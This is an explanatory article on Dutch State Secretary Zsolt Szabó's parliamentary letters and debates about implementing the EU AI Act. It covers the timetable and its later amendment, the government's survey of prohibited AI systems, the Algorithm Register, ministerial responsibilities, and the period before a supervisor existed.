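# Zsolt Szabó's letters to parliament on Dutch implementation of the EU AI Act

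## What the AI Act asked of the Netherlands, and what Szabó wrote

Zsolt Szabó was the Dutch State Secretary for Kingdom Relations and Digitalisation from 2 July 2024 to 3 June 2025. He was a junior minister for the Party for Freedom (PVV) in the Schoof cabinet, at the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (the Interior Ministry). Alexandra van Huffelen preceded him, and Eddie van Marum took over the portfolio after the PVV left the cabinet.

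Those eleven months coincided with the start of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, starting on 2 February 2025 with a set of bans. Members of the Dutch parliament wanted to know when each stage would begin, what it meant for the government's own systems and who would enforce it. The cabinet replied in written answers and in "Kamerbrieven", the formal letters in which Dutch ministers inform or answer the two houses of parliament.

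The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they can do. The European Commission's guide *AI Act* describes four levels. Article 5 prohibits the practices at the highest level, including social scoring, manipulative AI, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The second level covers high-risk systems, which the Act allows only under strict requirements because they can harm health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. The third level has transparency requirements. For example, people must be able to tell that a video is a deepfake. Most AI belongs to the lowest level, for which the Act sets no such requirements. General-purpose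 AI models, such as those underlying ChatGPT, have their own chapter in the Act, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them.

### Why a directly binding law still needed a Dutch one

The AI Act is a regulation, so unlike a European directive, it binds without being passed into national law. Its bans applied to Dutch companies and public bodies from the date in the European text. The Act also leaves member states little room to add rules of their own. Szabó told the Senate in May 2025 that they may not extend the high-risk requirements to other AI systems, since this could disturb the internal market and raise administrative costs.

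For enforcement, however, the Act obliges each member state to appoint market surveillance authorities, which check compliance and can impose penalties, and to write the rules on those penalties. In the Netherlands, inspectors can use such powers only if an act of parliament provides a basis for them. The Minister of Economic Affairs, Dirk Beljaarts, explained this in September 2024 in reply to written questions from a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house (*Vragen van het lid Rajkowski (VVD)*, 2024). He cited the government's own instructions for drafting laws. The implementing act (Uitvoeringswet) must provide this basis.

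Something can therefore be illegal before anyone has the power to punish it. Beljaarts said that a breach of the bans would be unlawful from the first day, that a victim could go to the civil courts, and that a supervisor, once appointed, could if necessary enforce the bans retroactively. Two months later, Szabó repeated the point about the civil courts but did not mention retroactive enforcement. He wrote only that supervisors could not use their powers until the implementing act was in force. The two accounts are compatible if a supervisor may later act on an earlier breach, but a member of parliament who read only Szabó's would have had a bleaker impression of enforcement.

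### The timetable, and what has changed since

Szabó's fullest account of the stages is answer 12 in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a list of questions and answers dated 8 November 2024. The Digital Affairs committee had asked whether supervision would be in order by 2 February 2025. Szabó replied with the full schedule, and six other answers in the list refer back to it. The table compares his dates with those in force in December 2026.

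| Rules | Date in Szabó's answers | Date in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; one further ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Appointment of supervisors, rules on penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
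| High-risk uses on the Act's list (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use by public bodies | 31 December 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Most of the differences come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law officially known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case. The main high-risk rules, which it postponed, would otherwise have begun to apply six days later.

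The Dutch cabinet summarised the Commission's original plan in the Tweede Kamer's *Fiche* (2025). The high-risk rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission decided that enough support for companies was available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final law dropped the Commission decision and made those two dates fixed.

The amending law gives two main reasons for the delay. One is the lack of technical standards, which tell developers how to meet the requirements in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The other reason is that member states were late in setting up their national authorities. The Netherlands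 was one of them. Szabó had warned in answer 12 that the Dutch legislation would not be ready by 2 August 2025. He added that the cabinet had argued unsuccessfully for longer implementation periods during the AI Act negotiations. The omnibus granted more time for the high-risk requirements but did not change the deadline for appointing supervisors.

The omnibus also made two smaller changes relevant to Szabó's answers. He had named medical devices and machinery as examples of the regulated products in the last stage. The omnibus has moved machinery out of that group, and the safety requirements for AI in machines will now come through the EU's separate machinery regulation, by 2 August 2028. It also softened the "AI literacy" duty in Article 4, which answer 12 did not mention, although the duty began on the same day as the bans and covered ministries as well as companies. Article 4 originally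 required organisations that provide or use AI to ensure their staff had sufficient knowledge of it. They now have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge.

The last row of the table differs from the others because the omnibus did not move its date. In answers 12 and 53, Szabó wrote that high-risk systems in government use before 2 August 2026 had to comply by 31 December 2030 if they underwent no significant change. Article 111(2) of the Act sets the deadline at 2 August 2030, as it did in the original version. The 31 December date is in the preceding paragraph, which covers parts of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, such as its border and visa databases. Someone at the ministry probably confused the two paragraphs. The error is five months, but it concerns the deadline that matters most to Dutch public bodies with older systems.

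Nobody in parliament seems to have noticed the discrepancy. In February 2025 senators of GroenLinks-PvdA, the combined green and labour group, quoted the passage with the December date but then referred to August 2030 themselves. They asked Szabó whether such a long period was desirable given the risks, and whether "the sooner, the better" did not apply. Szabó did not address the date in his reply. He agreed that public bodies should prepare well, and defended the period as time to work towards the requirements step by step. He noted that existing law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Dutch statute on administrative decisions, already covered these systems. For new systems, he thought it "very sensible" to look at the Act's requirements before buying or building.

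The omnibus has since widened the exemption by moving the cut-off from 2 August 2026 to the day the high-risk rules start. A public body can now put a system for one of the listed uses into service as late as 1 December 2027 and still have until August 2030 to comply, provided it does not significantly change the system's design.

### The documents and their occasions

Most of this information is in four of the papers sent to parliament during Szabó's term. They do not all have the same standing, because Szabó did not sign every one and one went to the other house.

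The earliest is the reply of 9 September 2024 to Rajkowski, a member of the Tweede Kamer for the conservative-liberal VVD. On 4 June 2024 the broadcaster NOS had reported on a letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called the company reckless and complained of a lack of oversight. Six days later, while the previous cabinet was still in office, Rajkowski submitted seven questions, including what the government could do before the Act applied in full. Beljaarts signed the reply, also on behalf of the state secretary. It binds Szabó as a statement of cabinet policy, but it is not his letter. The Tweede Kamer text of the reply gives 1 February 2025 as the start of the bans and 1 August 2025 as the start of the rules for general-purpose models, each a day early.

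On 8 November 2024 Szabó answered questions from the Digital Affairs committee, also on behalf of the ministers of Economic Affairs and of Justice and Security. The committee had submitted them on 25 October, after the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the state's spending and policy, reported that month on AI in central government. The Tweede Kamer list has 82 numbered questions and 74 answers, because Szabó answered some questions together. The committee asked about the risk categories, the timetable, copyright in training data, and the rent of a robot dog that the prison service was trying out (€7,500 a year). Szabó often gave little information about individual systems, explaining that he had no access to the data the auditors had collected. He offered to organise a working session with the committee on the themes it had raised.

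On 5 February 2025, three days after the bans took effect, the same committee asked about a survey of prohibited AI systems in government. Szabó answered on 17 March in a two-page letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), which he signed alone. He reported that the ministries had found no such systems in use.

The letter of 6 May 2025 went to the Senate, the upper house. The Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025) contains the letter and the questions that the Senate's digitalisation committee had sent on 19 February. These questions also arose from the Court of Audit's report, which the auditors had explained to the senators in person earlier in February. The committee had asked for a reply preferably within four weeks and received one after eleven. GroenLinks-PvdA had asked most of the questions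 and the VVD the rest, with other groups joining in. The VVD senators wanted to know, for instance, whether AI could have a quality mark like the Euro NCAP crash ratings for cars. Szabó thought this impossible because AI has no standard set of requirements or test procedures comparable to those for a collision.

In his 12 answers to 15 numbered questions, Szabó also wrote that the Act would oblige all public bodies to register their high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026. He said this required no changes to the Algorithm Register, where Dutch authorities publicly describe the algorithms they use. The omnibus has since postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so in practice the duty to register will also start later. According to the Eerste Kamer record, Szabó promised a robust system of supervision under a market surveillance authority "yet to be appointed", and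 he was out of office four weeks later.

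## The February 2025 bans and the government's own AI systems

When the bans took effect on 2 February 2025, no Dutch supervisor could yet enforce them, and the ministries carried out the first check of the state's own AI themselves.

### The survey of prohibited systems

The survey began in early November 2024, three months before the bans, when CIO Rijk, the central government's chief information officer, sent a formal request for information to the ministries' chief information officers. Szabó described the request in his letter of 17 March 2025 to the Tweede Kamer. It covered each ministry, including the agencies, inspectorates and independent administrative bodies under its minister's responsibility. One such body is UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits. The survey did not cover municipalities, provinces or water boards.

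CIO Rijk also supplied guidance on how to identify AI systems and assign them to the right category. Each ministry then decided for itself whether it used anything that Article 5 prohibits. The request contained four questions:

- How many AI systems does the organisation use that fall under the prohibited practices, and which are they?
- Which prohibited systems were in use but have since been switched off?
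- Which prohibited systems are in use under one of the exceptions, and why does the exception apply?
- In which work processes are the prohibited systems found?

The ministries replied that neither they nor the bodies under them used any prohibited system. They also reported no systems stopped because of the survey. Szabó gave no separate result for the third question. Presumably no ministry relied on an exception, since none classified a system as prohibited, but he did not say so.

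Ministries had to send in details only of systems they judged to be prohibited or exempt, so their replies don't show how many systems they examined. Nobody outside a ministry could use the replies to check whether it had classified doubtful cases correctly. Szabó acknowledged that there was no complete central overview of the systems examined or of what they did.

In October 2024 the Digital Affairs committee had already asked Szabó how he would prevent ministries from classifying the risk of their systems too low. In answers that the Tweede Kamer published on 8 November, he listed the available help (guidance documents, a working group, a consultation hour and webinars) and referred to the future supervision of the AI Act. The committee also asked what share of the systems then in use would become illegal, but he gave no estimate.

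Preselect Recidive, a tool that police and prosecutors use to estimate whether a young suspect will reoffend, shows why classification can be difficult. Article 5 bans AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime, but not AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts about a person's involvement in a crime. Teun Struycken, the state secretary for legal protection, defended the tool in a debate on 28 January, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025). He said that prosecutors used the outcome only as advice, alongside other information about the young person. Research for his ministry had found shortcomings, and work on a better version had started at the end of 2024.

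Struycken's description suggests that the tool falls outside the ban, if it counts as AI under the Act at all. However, he was answering questions about data protection, and his own ministry was responsible for the tool. Szabó named no individual systems in his March letter, so members of parliament could not tell whether the survey had covered the tool or how the ministry had classified it.

### The Court of Audit's figures

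The survey can be compared with one other source, the Court of Audit's October 2024 report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. The committee noted in its questions that the auditors had found no systems with an unacceptable risk, the level that Article 5 covers. This agrees with the survey but only weakly confirms it because, as Szabó pointed out, the auditors had also relied on self-assessments, which the organisations had completed in a short time.

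Senators quoted the auditors' other, less reassuring findings in the questions that the Eerste Kamer published with Szabó's reply. The organisations had made no risk assessment for more than half of the AI systems they reported, including a third of those with a high risk. The assessments they had made ranged from privacy tests to analyses they had devised themselves, because central government had no common instrument.

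A system without a risk assessment is not necessarily illegal. An official can tell without a written assessment that software for searching an archive is not social scoring. It is less obvious whether a system that selects or assesses people is illegal, and an organisation would normally use a risk assessment to work that out.

The committee asked Szabó about 81 systems that, according to the auditors, had no risk assessment, and another 74 for which it was unclear whether one existed. He replied that he did not know to what extent organisations had analysed the risks. He agreed that a risk assessment was a precondition for using AI in government, but he based this on a duty that the Act would introduce later for high-risk systems. He thought that organisations should first assess a system with unknown risks and then decide whether to stop it, if necessary only partly or temporarily, and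 that they did not have to switch it off immediately.

His answer about UWV shows how quickly such an inventory goes out of date. The agency had reported ten AI applications to the auditors. By November 2024 it had started using two new ones and was running about fifteen experiments. It had also removed three from its list, because it had switched off AI components in widely used office software such as Jira and Trello. An organisation can thus acquire AI through a supplier's software without deciding to build or buy an AI system.

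### Kathmann's yes-or-no question

The debate of 28 January 2025 took place five days before the bans began. Szabó had expected the ministries' replies to the survey at the end of that month. Barbara Kathmann, a GroenLinks-PvdA MP, asked him for "a clear yes or no" on whether the Netherlands would comply with the AI Act from the following week. She also asked whether the cabinet had any idea which of its systems the Act covered.

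Her main example was live facial recognition. The previous year, the Tweede Kamer had adopted her motion to stop facial recognition in places where the law did not allow it. She said she was told at the time that the AI Act would solve the problem. The February date was now a week away and there was still no Dutch law, so she argued that the government had to stop these systems at once.

Kathmann described the ban more broadly than the Act does. Article 5 prohibits live facial recognition only for law enforcement and only in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions such as the search for a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. A colleague asked her about the face scan that members undergo when they enter the parliament building, which the ban is unlikely to cover. She defended the scan as necessary for her colleagues' safety, but wanted a proper legal basis wherever the government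 used the technology. Her argument was sound for the police, who can use the exceptions only if a national law allows it.

Kathmann had asked whether the Netherlands complied with the AI Act. Szabó first said that organisations had to stop any prohibited system, and then wrote, "The answer is yes." He added that, as far as was known, the Dutch government complied with the first provisions, on prohibited AI systems, so his answer covered only the government and the bans.

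Kathmann said she was "flabbergasted" by his certainty. She said the Court of Audit had just reported that the government had no overview of half the AI systems it used and did not analyse their risks. She added that it was easy to say you complied if you did not know what you had. Szabó replied that his answer concerned only prohibited systems and that "we" had looked at those. She asked whether anyone had also looked at the half the government had no overview of. He hesitated, said he was still thinking about the answer, and promised to return to it in the second round.

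When she repeated the question at the end of the evening, he said that organisations had given priority to the prohibited practices and looked for those specifically. He added that this concerned a limited number of applications and that the next phase of the Act would not start until August 2026. This reasonably describes a targeted search, but it did not answer her question, because an organisation can search for prohibited uses only among the systems it knows it has.

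None of Szabó's replies mentioned facial recognition. In earlier written questions, the committee had asked for a list of all AI systems used by the police, including experiments. He referred the committee to the Algorithm Register and gave a few general examples, such as software that makes images and audio recordings searchable.

In the same debate Szabó was more cautious about illegal algorithms, saying he could not rule out with one hundred per cent certainty that the government still had some. In March 2024 a member of parliament, Idsinga, had requested a list of all ministry algorithms that might be illegal, following advice from the state's lawyers. The cabinet later decided not to make one. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, had advised that automated risk selection needs no specific law if it affects people only after meaningful human intervention.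 Members for BBB and DENK had asked whether this meant that the government no longer had any illegal algorithms.

This does not contradict his "yes" to Kathmann, because the two questions concerned different laws, but it does show how little the cabinet knew about its algorithms in general. Instead of the list, a network of public service organisations would ask its members how they met the AP's conditions. Each would describe two of its selection tools, and Szabó expected to report the results by the end of 2025. Jesse Six Dijkstra of the party NSC thought this amounted to the inventory the cabinet had just cancelled. Szabó called it a "parallel" process. Because each organisation would describe only two tools, the process could produce a sample but not the list Idsinga had requested.

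By May 2025 Szabó had the completed survey to refer to, and his answer to the Senate was more careful than the one he had given Kathmann. GroenLinks-PvdA senators recalled that he had thought it unlikely that public bodies would knowingly use harmful AI, and asked whether he could rule out that they did so, knowingly or unknowingly. Szabó replied that he could not do so "with absolute certainty", but that the earlier inventory had found no prohibited practices. He said the government was encouraging public bodies to make a full inventory of their AI systems, as the association of municipalities had also recommended in January. The senators had asked about harm, but CIO Rijk's survey covered only prohibited systems. It did not ask about legal systems that work badly, which can also harm people, for example by wrongly selecting them for a fraud investigation.

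### The promise to fill the Algorithm Register

The cabinet's main instrument for high-risk systems was the Algorithm Register. The government launched it in 2022, partly in response to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The law did not require public bodies to use it, but the ministries had promised parliament that they would register at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

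In his opening statement to the debate on 28 January, Szabó gave an earlier deadline, saying that the ministries had promised to finish by 1 February 2025, only four days later. This was almost certainly a slip, because later that evening he gave the deadline as the end of the year, as he had in his written answers of November and would again in his May letter to the Senate. He may have been thinking of a separate CIO Rijk request about high-risk systems, to which he expected replies in February.

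Members of parliament cited several percentages to show how empty the register was. The senators took the Court of Audit's figure of 5% to be the share of high-risk systems that were registered, whereas the Tweede Kamer committee described it as the share of all AI systems. The committee's reading is more likely, because Szabó replied that not all the systems the auditors counted had to be registered, which made it hard to estimate what share was missing. In the January debate, several members mentioned 2%, a figure from the Open State Foundation, which campaigns for transparent government. Others referred to a newspaper's estimate that the government used 16,000 algorithms. The register had 721 entries the day before the debate, which would be about 4.5% of that number. Szabó did not give a percentage, because nobody knew how many algorithms that affected citizens the government used.

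Szabó wanted faster progress. He told the committee that if he were still there in twelve years and had to report that the share had risen from 2% to 4%, "we" would really have done something wrong. A member for BBB asked when public bodies would no longer be allowed to use an unregistered algorithm. Szabó did not give a date, but said he would take stock around the summer and then consider legislation.

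Parliament returned to the register on 20 February 2025, in a short debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*. Six Dijkstra proposed a motion requesting a registration plan from each ministry before the summer and a progress letter at the end of the year. The plans would cover high-risk AI and other algorithms with a significant effect on people, such as those that select them for checks. Szabó left the decision on this motion to parliament. He advised against a motion by Ergin, a member for DENK, for a list of algorithms whose results affect people without meaningful human intervention, saying the register already met that request. Ergin objected that only 4% of algorithms were in it.

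Szabó had left office by the time the cabinet decided on legislation. His successor Van Marum wrote to the Tweede Kamer on 9 September 2025 that he did not think a legal duty to register was appropriate for now. He preferred to turn the government's existing guidance on algorithms into a standard that independent auditors could test. Organisations would then account for the results to their elected councils or other governing bodies. He also asked the central government's audit service to examine the quality and completeness of the register.

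By then the register contained 1,000 algorithms, up from 675 eight months earlier, on 1 January. The increase does not show whether the ministries were on course to keep their promise, because the total includes entries from municipalities and other public bodies, as well as algorithms that are not high-risk AI. Van Marum did not say how many high-risk systems the ministries had, a number needed to measure their progress. He repeated the end-of-2025 deadline and announced a progress letter for the same time.

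The AI Act does not make the Dutch register compulsory either, although Szabó's letter to the Senate could give that impression. Article 49 requires registration in an EU database, so a ministry could comply with the Act and still leave its system out of the Dutch register, unless the Netherlands makes its own rule.

### Older systems and the 2030 deadline

The GroenLinks-PvdA senators had questioned giving public bodies so long, until August 2030, to bring existing high-risk systems into line with the Act. But Article 111 is stricter for the government than for companies. A high-risk system that a bank already uses when the rules begin to apply is exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly, whereas a public body must bring an equally old system into compliance by 2030 even if it changes nothing.

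The Court of Audit's findings weaken Szabó's defence that other laws already covered these systems. Those laws were in force when the auditors collected their data, but organisations had still done no risk assessment for a third of the high-risk systems they reported.

The extra time does not apply to prohibited practices. A ministry that concluded in the winter of 2024–2025 that a doubtful system was high-risk could keep using it unchanged for another five and a half years before the Act's high-risk requirements applied, but it had until 2 February to switch off any system it found to be prohibited.

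## How the work was divided between the ministries

No single member of the Schoof cabinet was responsible for the AI Act. Szabó's Interior Ministry wrote the frameworks for the government's own use of AI and helped public bodies apply them. Economic Affairs dealt with companies and the market and led the preparations for supervision, while the Ministry of Justice and Security helped design the supervision. Each minister also remained responsible for their own ministry's AI systems, so it was unclear who could intervene if a ministry used a system it should not.

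### Szabó's powers under the CIO system

In answer 2 of the list the Tweede Kamer published on 8 November 2024, Szabó said his role was to set frameworks, support public bodies at all levels of government and, where necessary, spur them on. He wanted them to take a uniform approach, but each ministry had to make sure it used AI responsibly.

The legal basis for his role was the Besluit CIO-stelsel, a decree on the chief information officers (CIOs) of central government. Szabó wrote in answer 4 that at many ministries and agencies, the CIO was responsible for the proper use of AI, while a data protection officer oversaw the protection of personal data. He did not say who was responsible at the others. The ministries of Economic Affairs, Climate and Agriculture shared a CIO office, which Szabó said partly explained why the Court of Audit seemed to have found so many AI systems there.

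The decree allowed Szabó to monitor and coordinate. He gave as examples CIO Rijk's requests to the ministries about prohibited and high-risk systems. In question 3 the committee asked whether he could force ministries to switch off undesirable AI systems. His answer was in effect no, since he named no power to do so. He repeated that he could monitor and coordinate, and said supervisors would check compliance with the AI Act, including whether organisations had put their systems in the right risk category.

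His reference to the supervisors also answered only part of the committee's question. The committee had asked about undesirable systems, and a system can be undesirable without breaking the AI Act. A supervisor could not use the Act to stop such a system. The decision to stop it would remain with the minister whose ministry used it.

Under the CIO system, each ministry's own CIO, not Szabó, could veto large IT projects. He explained in a debate three days later that a project with an IT component of more than €5 million could go ahead only if that CIO gave a positive opinion. Many AI tools, such as the prison service's rented robot dog, cost far less than this threshold.

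In question 13 the committee asked whether Szabó's mandate might be too weak. Without answering yes or no, he wrote that the task required more than a mandate, and that budget, capacity and responsibility for the system also had to match the policy. The government was revising the CIO system to achieve this, which implies that they did not yet match. He also listed others who were supposed to keep the ministries in line with the policy, including the central government's audit service, the Court of Audit, the CIO offices, parliament and the future AI Act supervisors. Of these, only the supervisors would be able to impose penalties under the Act.

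### The Algorithm Framework and other help

Szabó's main instrument was the Algorithm Framework (Algoritmekader), an online collection of the rules and guidance that apply when public bodies develop or use algorithms. When the committee asked him for all the internal protocols on AI in ministries and agencies, he referred it to this framework, which was meant to bring them together for the whole of government. The framework covers simpler algorithms as well as AI systems, which is useful because some of the selection tools that public bodies use to decide whom to check may not count as AI under the Act.

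In November 2024 officials were still adding the requirements of the AI Act to the framework. Szabó wrote that they would finish in the first quarter of 2025 at the latest, but three days later he told the committee to expect the updated version by the end of 2024. If the update had taken until the later date, public bodies would have had to check their systems against the bans before the framework fully covered the Act. CIO Rijk did give the ministries separate guidance with its survey.

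The framework helps an organisation make its own decision. When the committee asked Szabó which of the auditors' nine categories of AI he considered most and least desirable, he said it depended on the application and its context, and that the framework provided a basis for weighing these.

Municipalities, provinces and water boards could also get help. For example, the ministry approached public bodies about the Algorithm Register and offered a guide, templates from software suppliers, an implementation team, introductory sessions and a regional tour. When the committee asked about 82 applications of AI in inspection and enforcement, Szabó could only recommend that government organisations register those that were not high-risk.

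### Economic Affairs and the preparation of supervision

Szabó wrote in answer 12 that the ministries involved were working out the best arrangement for supervision "under the leadership of" the ministries of Economic Affairs, the Interior, and Justice and Security. Many other ministries and supervisors had to take part because AI is used in so many sectors and the Act touches so many existing laws.

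In practice, Economic Affairs was ahead of the other two ministries. In 2024 it gave €3.1 million to the AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, to prepare the country for supervision of the AI Act. Beljaarts reported this in his September 2024 reply to Rajkowski's questions in the Tweede Kamer. The AP's share was for its algorithm coordination directorate, which identifies risks, promotes cooperation between supervisors and encourages them to give guidance. Economic Affairs was thus paying for preparations at a body whose regular budget comes from Justice and Security. The two supervisors' advice then went to all three ministries.

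Who signed each document depended on its subject. Beljaarts signed the reply to Rajkowski, which mostly concerned developers. In it, he described the Act as the legal foundation for regulating AI as a product. Szabó signed the November answers on the government's own AI. However, both documents dealt with supervision, so a member of parliament could learn from either one when enforcement of the bans would begin.

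### The budget debate of 11 November 2024

Szabó and Beljaarts appeared with David van Weel, the Minister of Justice and Security, in a debate on the digital parts of their three budgets, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2024). Szabó said 197 questions had come in, and he left some for a written reply. He and Beljaarts divided the main questions on AI as follows.

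| Question | Who replied | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Why is there no single risk classification for the whole government? | Szabó | The AI Act has one, and organisations assess their own systems |
| What happens if the government still uses prohibited systems in February 2025? | Szabó | People can go to the civil courts, and supervisors can act later |
| Will public bodies explain how AI contributed to their actions? | Szabó | Yes, as far as possible |
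| When will there be an advisory council on AI? | Szabó | The cabinet is still exploring the options |
| Will the Netherlands invest in an "AI factory" in Groningen, with computing power for developers? | Beljaarts | Economic Affairs is studying this with the Interior and Education ministries |
| Can developers train AI on European data? | Beljaarts | Yes, and European privacy regulators are working on an opinion |

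The ministries divided the work fairly logically between government use and the economy, but some subjects moved between ministers. In September, Beljaarts expected to share the results of the study on an advisory council that autumn. In November, Szabó took the question and could not give a date, but promised one in writing.

In his reply on the bans, Szabó also moved closer to Beljaarts's account of retroactive enforcement. He now said supervisors could act on reports they had received before supervision was in place.

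Kathmann was not satisfied with the reply on classification. She pointed out that every ministry applied the Act's categories in its own way and had an incentive to choose a lower-risk category, because that meant less work. Szabó said he would look into the incentive. He was discussing classification with other levels of government, and warned that otherwise everyone would do it for themselves. He had seen the same problem on a recent visit to Denmark.

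Kathmann also asked whether the guidance and meetings Szabó had listed in his written answers were enough to get wrong systems switched off in time. Szabó now criticised such activities himself, saying that his ministry's projects included a great many workshops, webinars and working groups, which cost a lot of money and made little progress. He promised Kathmann a letter with deadlines, but in his speech he did not answer her question about what mandate he had to enforce compliance.

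Szabó was not always sure where his role ended. When Valize, of his own party, the PVV, asked about municipal waste containers that depended on the old 2G mobile network, Szabó replied that he was responsible for digitalisation within central government in general and coordinated with the lower levels, but had not realised until that day that this might include the containers. He was also unsure whether his role covered AI in hospitals. He wanted to run policy on subjects such as AI through all levels of government like a "knitting needle".

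### Complaints about scattered responsibility

Kathmann, from the largest opposition party, opened her speech by saying she would have preferred to face a Minister for Digital Affairs with a proper budget. She asked all three ministers to explain what they understood by digitalisation and which of their work it covered. Valize, from the largest governing party, said that responsibility was divided among three ministries although digital matters affected all of them, and that Szabó was the only member of the cabinet who really dealt with such matters. He suggested that ministries keep a progress sheet for each digital project, motion and European law, with Szabó overseeing it.

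The two members had also examined the budgets on behalf of the committee. They found that funding and responsibility for European digital laws seemed "splintered" and that the money was hard to trace. They looked only at laws for which the Tweede Kamer had already received an implementing bill, which were the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Data Governance Act. The AI Act did not have one yet, but the same problem could easily arise there because it involved the same three ministries. Kathmann's own proposals for the AP, for example, would have taken an extra €5 million a year from the Justice budget and another €5 million from the Interior budget.

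Szabó agreed that parliament needed a better view of the spending. He said ministries pay for digital work out of their general policy budgets, so this spending does not appear separately in the accounts, and he thought a proper overview would take about another year. He did not take up the idea of a single minister. He expected more money because Prime Minister Dick Schoof had told the Senate that digitalisation needed substantially more, but the cabinet had not yet decided how much.

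The Tweede Kamer's debate on algorithms on 28 January 2025 was another example of this division. The State Secretary for Finance, whose portfolio included the tax authorities, was ill. Szabó stood in on factual questions as far as he could, but more substantive questions had to wait for a written reply from Finance. In the same debate, Buijsse, a VVD member, complained about "islands" in government that each used their own procedures to design digital services, and called for a common language for the tax authorities, the water boards and the smallest municipalities, so that they could prevent mistakes before an algorithm went into use. A common framework such as Szabó's could help, but only if all these bodies applied it.

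### The portfolios after Szabó

Szabó left before the government had finished revising the CIO system. Van Marum wrote to the Tweede Kamer on 11 July 2025 to describe its progress. The revised decree would add officials for privacy, data and technology, as well as rules to help the ministries' systems work together. The council of CIOs had new rules of procedure. The audit service and the advisory council that reviews government IT projects had also identified improvements, for instance in monitoring and in how ministries share information. Van Marum promised more details in the autumn.

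These changes could give the Interior Ministry better information, but Van Marum mentioned no new power to stop another ministry's AI system. In the same letter he wrote that every ministry and agency was responsible for managing its own IT. He planned to include common frameworks for digital autonomy in a separate coordination decree, which applies to information systems that several ministries use. Those frameworks concern dependence on suppliers rather than the risks of an algorithm.

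By then the government had also published the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy, which Szabó had hoped to finish around the end of March 2025. He had wanted it to set a few shared priorities for central government, municipalities, provinces and water boards in no more than ten pages. AI became one of its six priorities.

Willemijn Aerdts of the liberal party D66 is State Secretary for the Digital Economy and Digital Sovereignty in the Jetten cabinet, which took office on 23 February 2026. Her post is at the Ministry of Economic Affairs, which already led on supervision, and the cabinet's letter on supervision followed in April. The Interior Ministry had previously worked on digital sovereignty too, at least for the government's own systems. Kathmann had asked for a minister rather than a state secretary. Aerdts's title does not mention the government's own use of AI, which had been the core of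 Szabó's work.

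## The implementing act and the period without a supervisor

The Act gave countries until 2 August 2025 to appoint supervisors, so even one that met the deadline could have gone six months with nobody to enforce the Act's bans. In answer 12 of the list that the Tweede Kamer published on 8 November 2024, Szabó warned that the Netherlands would still have no supervisor for prohibited AI on 2 August because the implementing act would not be ready.

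The Dutch law was delayed because many ministries and supervisors had to agree and because the bill had to go through every step of the legislative process, including compulsory consultations and tests. The length of that process was also why the cabinet had argued in Brussels for longer deadlines. Szabó gave no new date for the law, but he wanted a decision on the supervisory arrangement as soon as possible so that the intended supervisors could start preparing.

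### Going to court instead

In the meantime, Szabó wrote, citizens or companies that suffered damage from a breach of the bans could still sue in the civil courts, because a breach counted as a tort (onrechtmatige daad).

Article 5 prohibits scoring people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. If a letting agency had turned down a prospective tenant in March 2025 because software gave her a low score based on two years of her social media posts, she could have claimed damages and asked the court to order the agency to stop using the score. She would not have needed a lawyer for a claim of up to €25,000.

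Winning would be harder. Under the Dutch Civil Code, breaching a legal duty is unlawful, but the claimant must also show that the breach is attributable to the defendant and caused her damage, and the rule must be meant to protect against that kind of damage. The ban should meet this last condition, since it exists to protect people from unfair exclusion. Her main difficulty would be proving that the software was an AI system as the Act defines it and not a simple points formula, that it had scored her in the prohibited way, and that the agency refused her because of the score. If twenty others had applied for the same flat, she would probably have lost only a chance of getting it, so her compensation would be small.

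Most of the evidence would be on the agency's computers. Data protection law could help her, because it gives people the right to see their own data and, for fully automated decisions, to have the logic explained. She could also complain to the AP, which already had the power to act against unlawful use of personal data. If the score disadvantaged her because of her origin, for example, she could also rely on equal treatment law. Beljaarts had mentioned both laws in his September 2024 reply to Rajkowski, in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2024).

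But no Dutch authority could investigate the agency for social scoring as such. None could use the AI Act to demand the software's technical documentation, order the supplier to withdraw the software or impose the Act's fine, which can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. A court order in her favour would bind the agency, but another agency could keep using the same product until someone sued that agency too.

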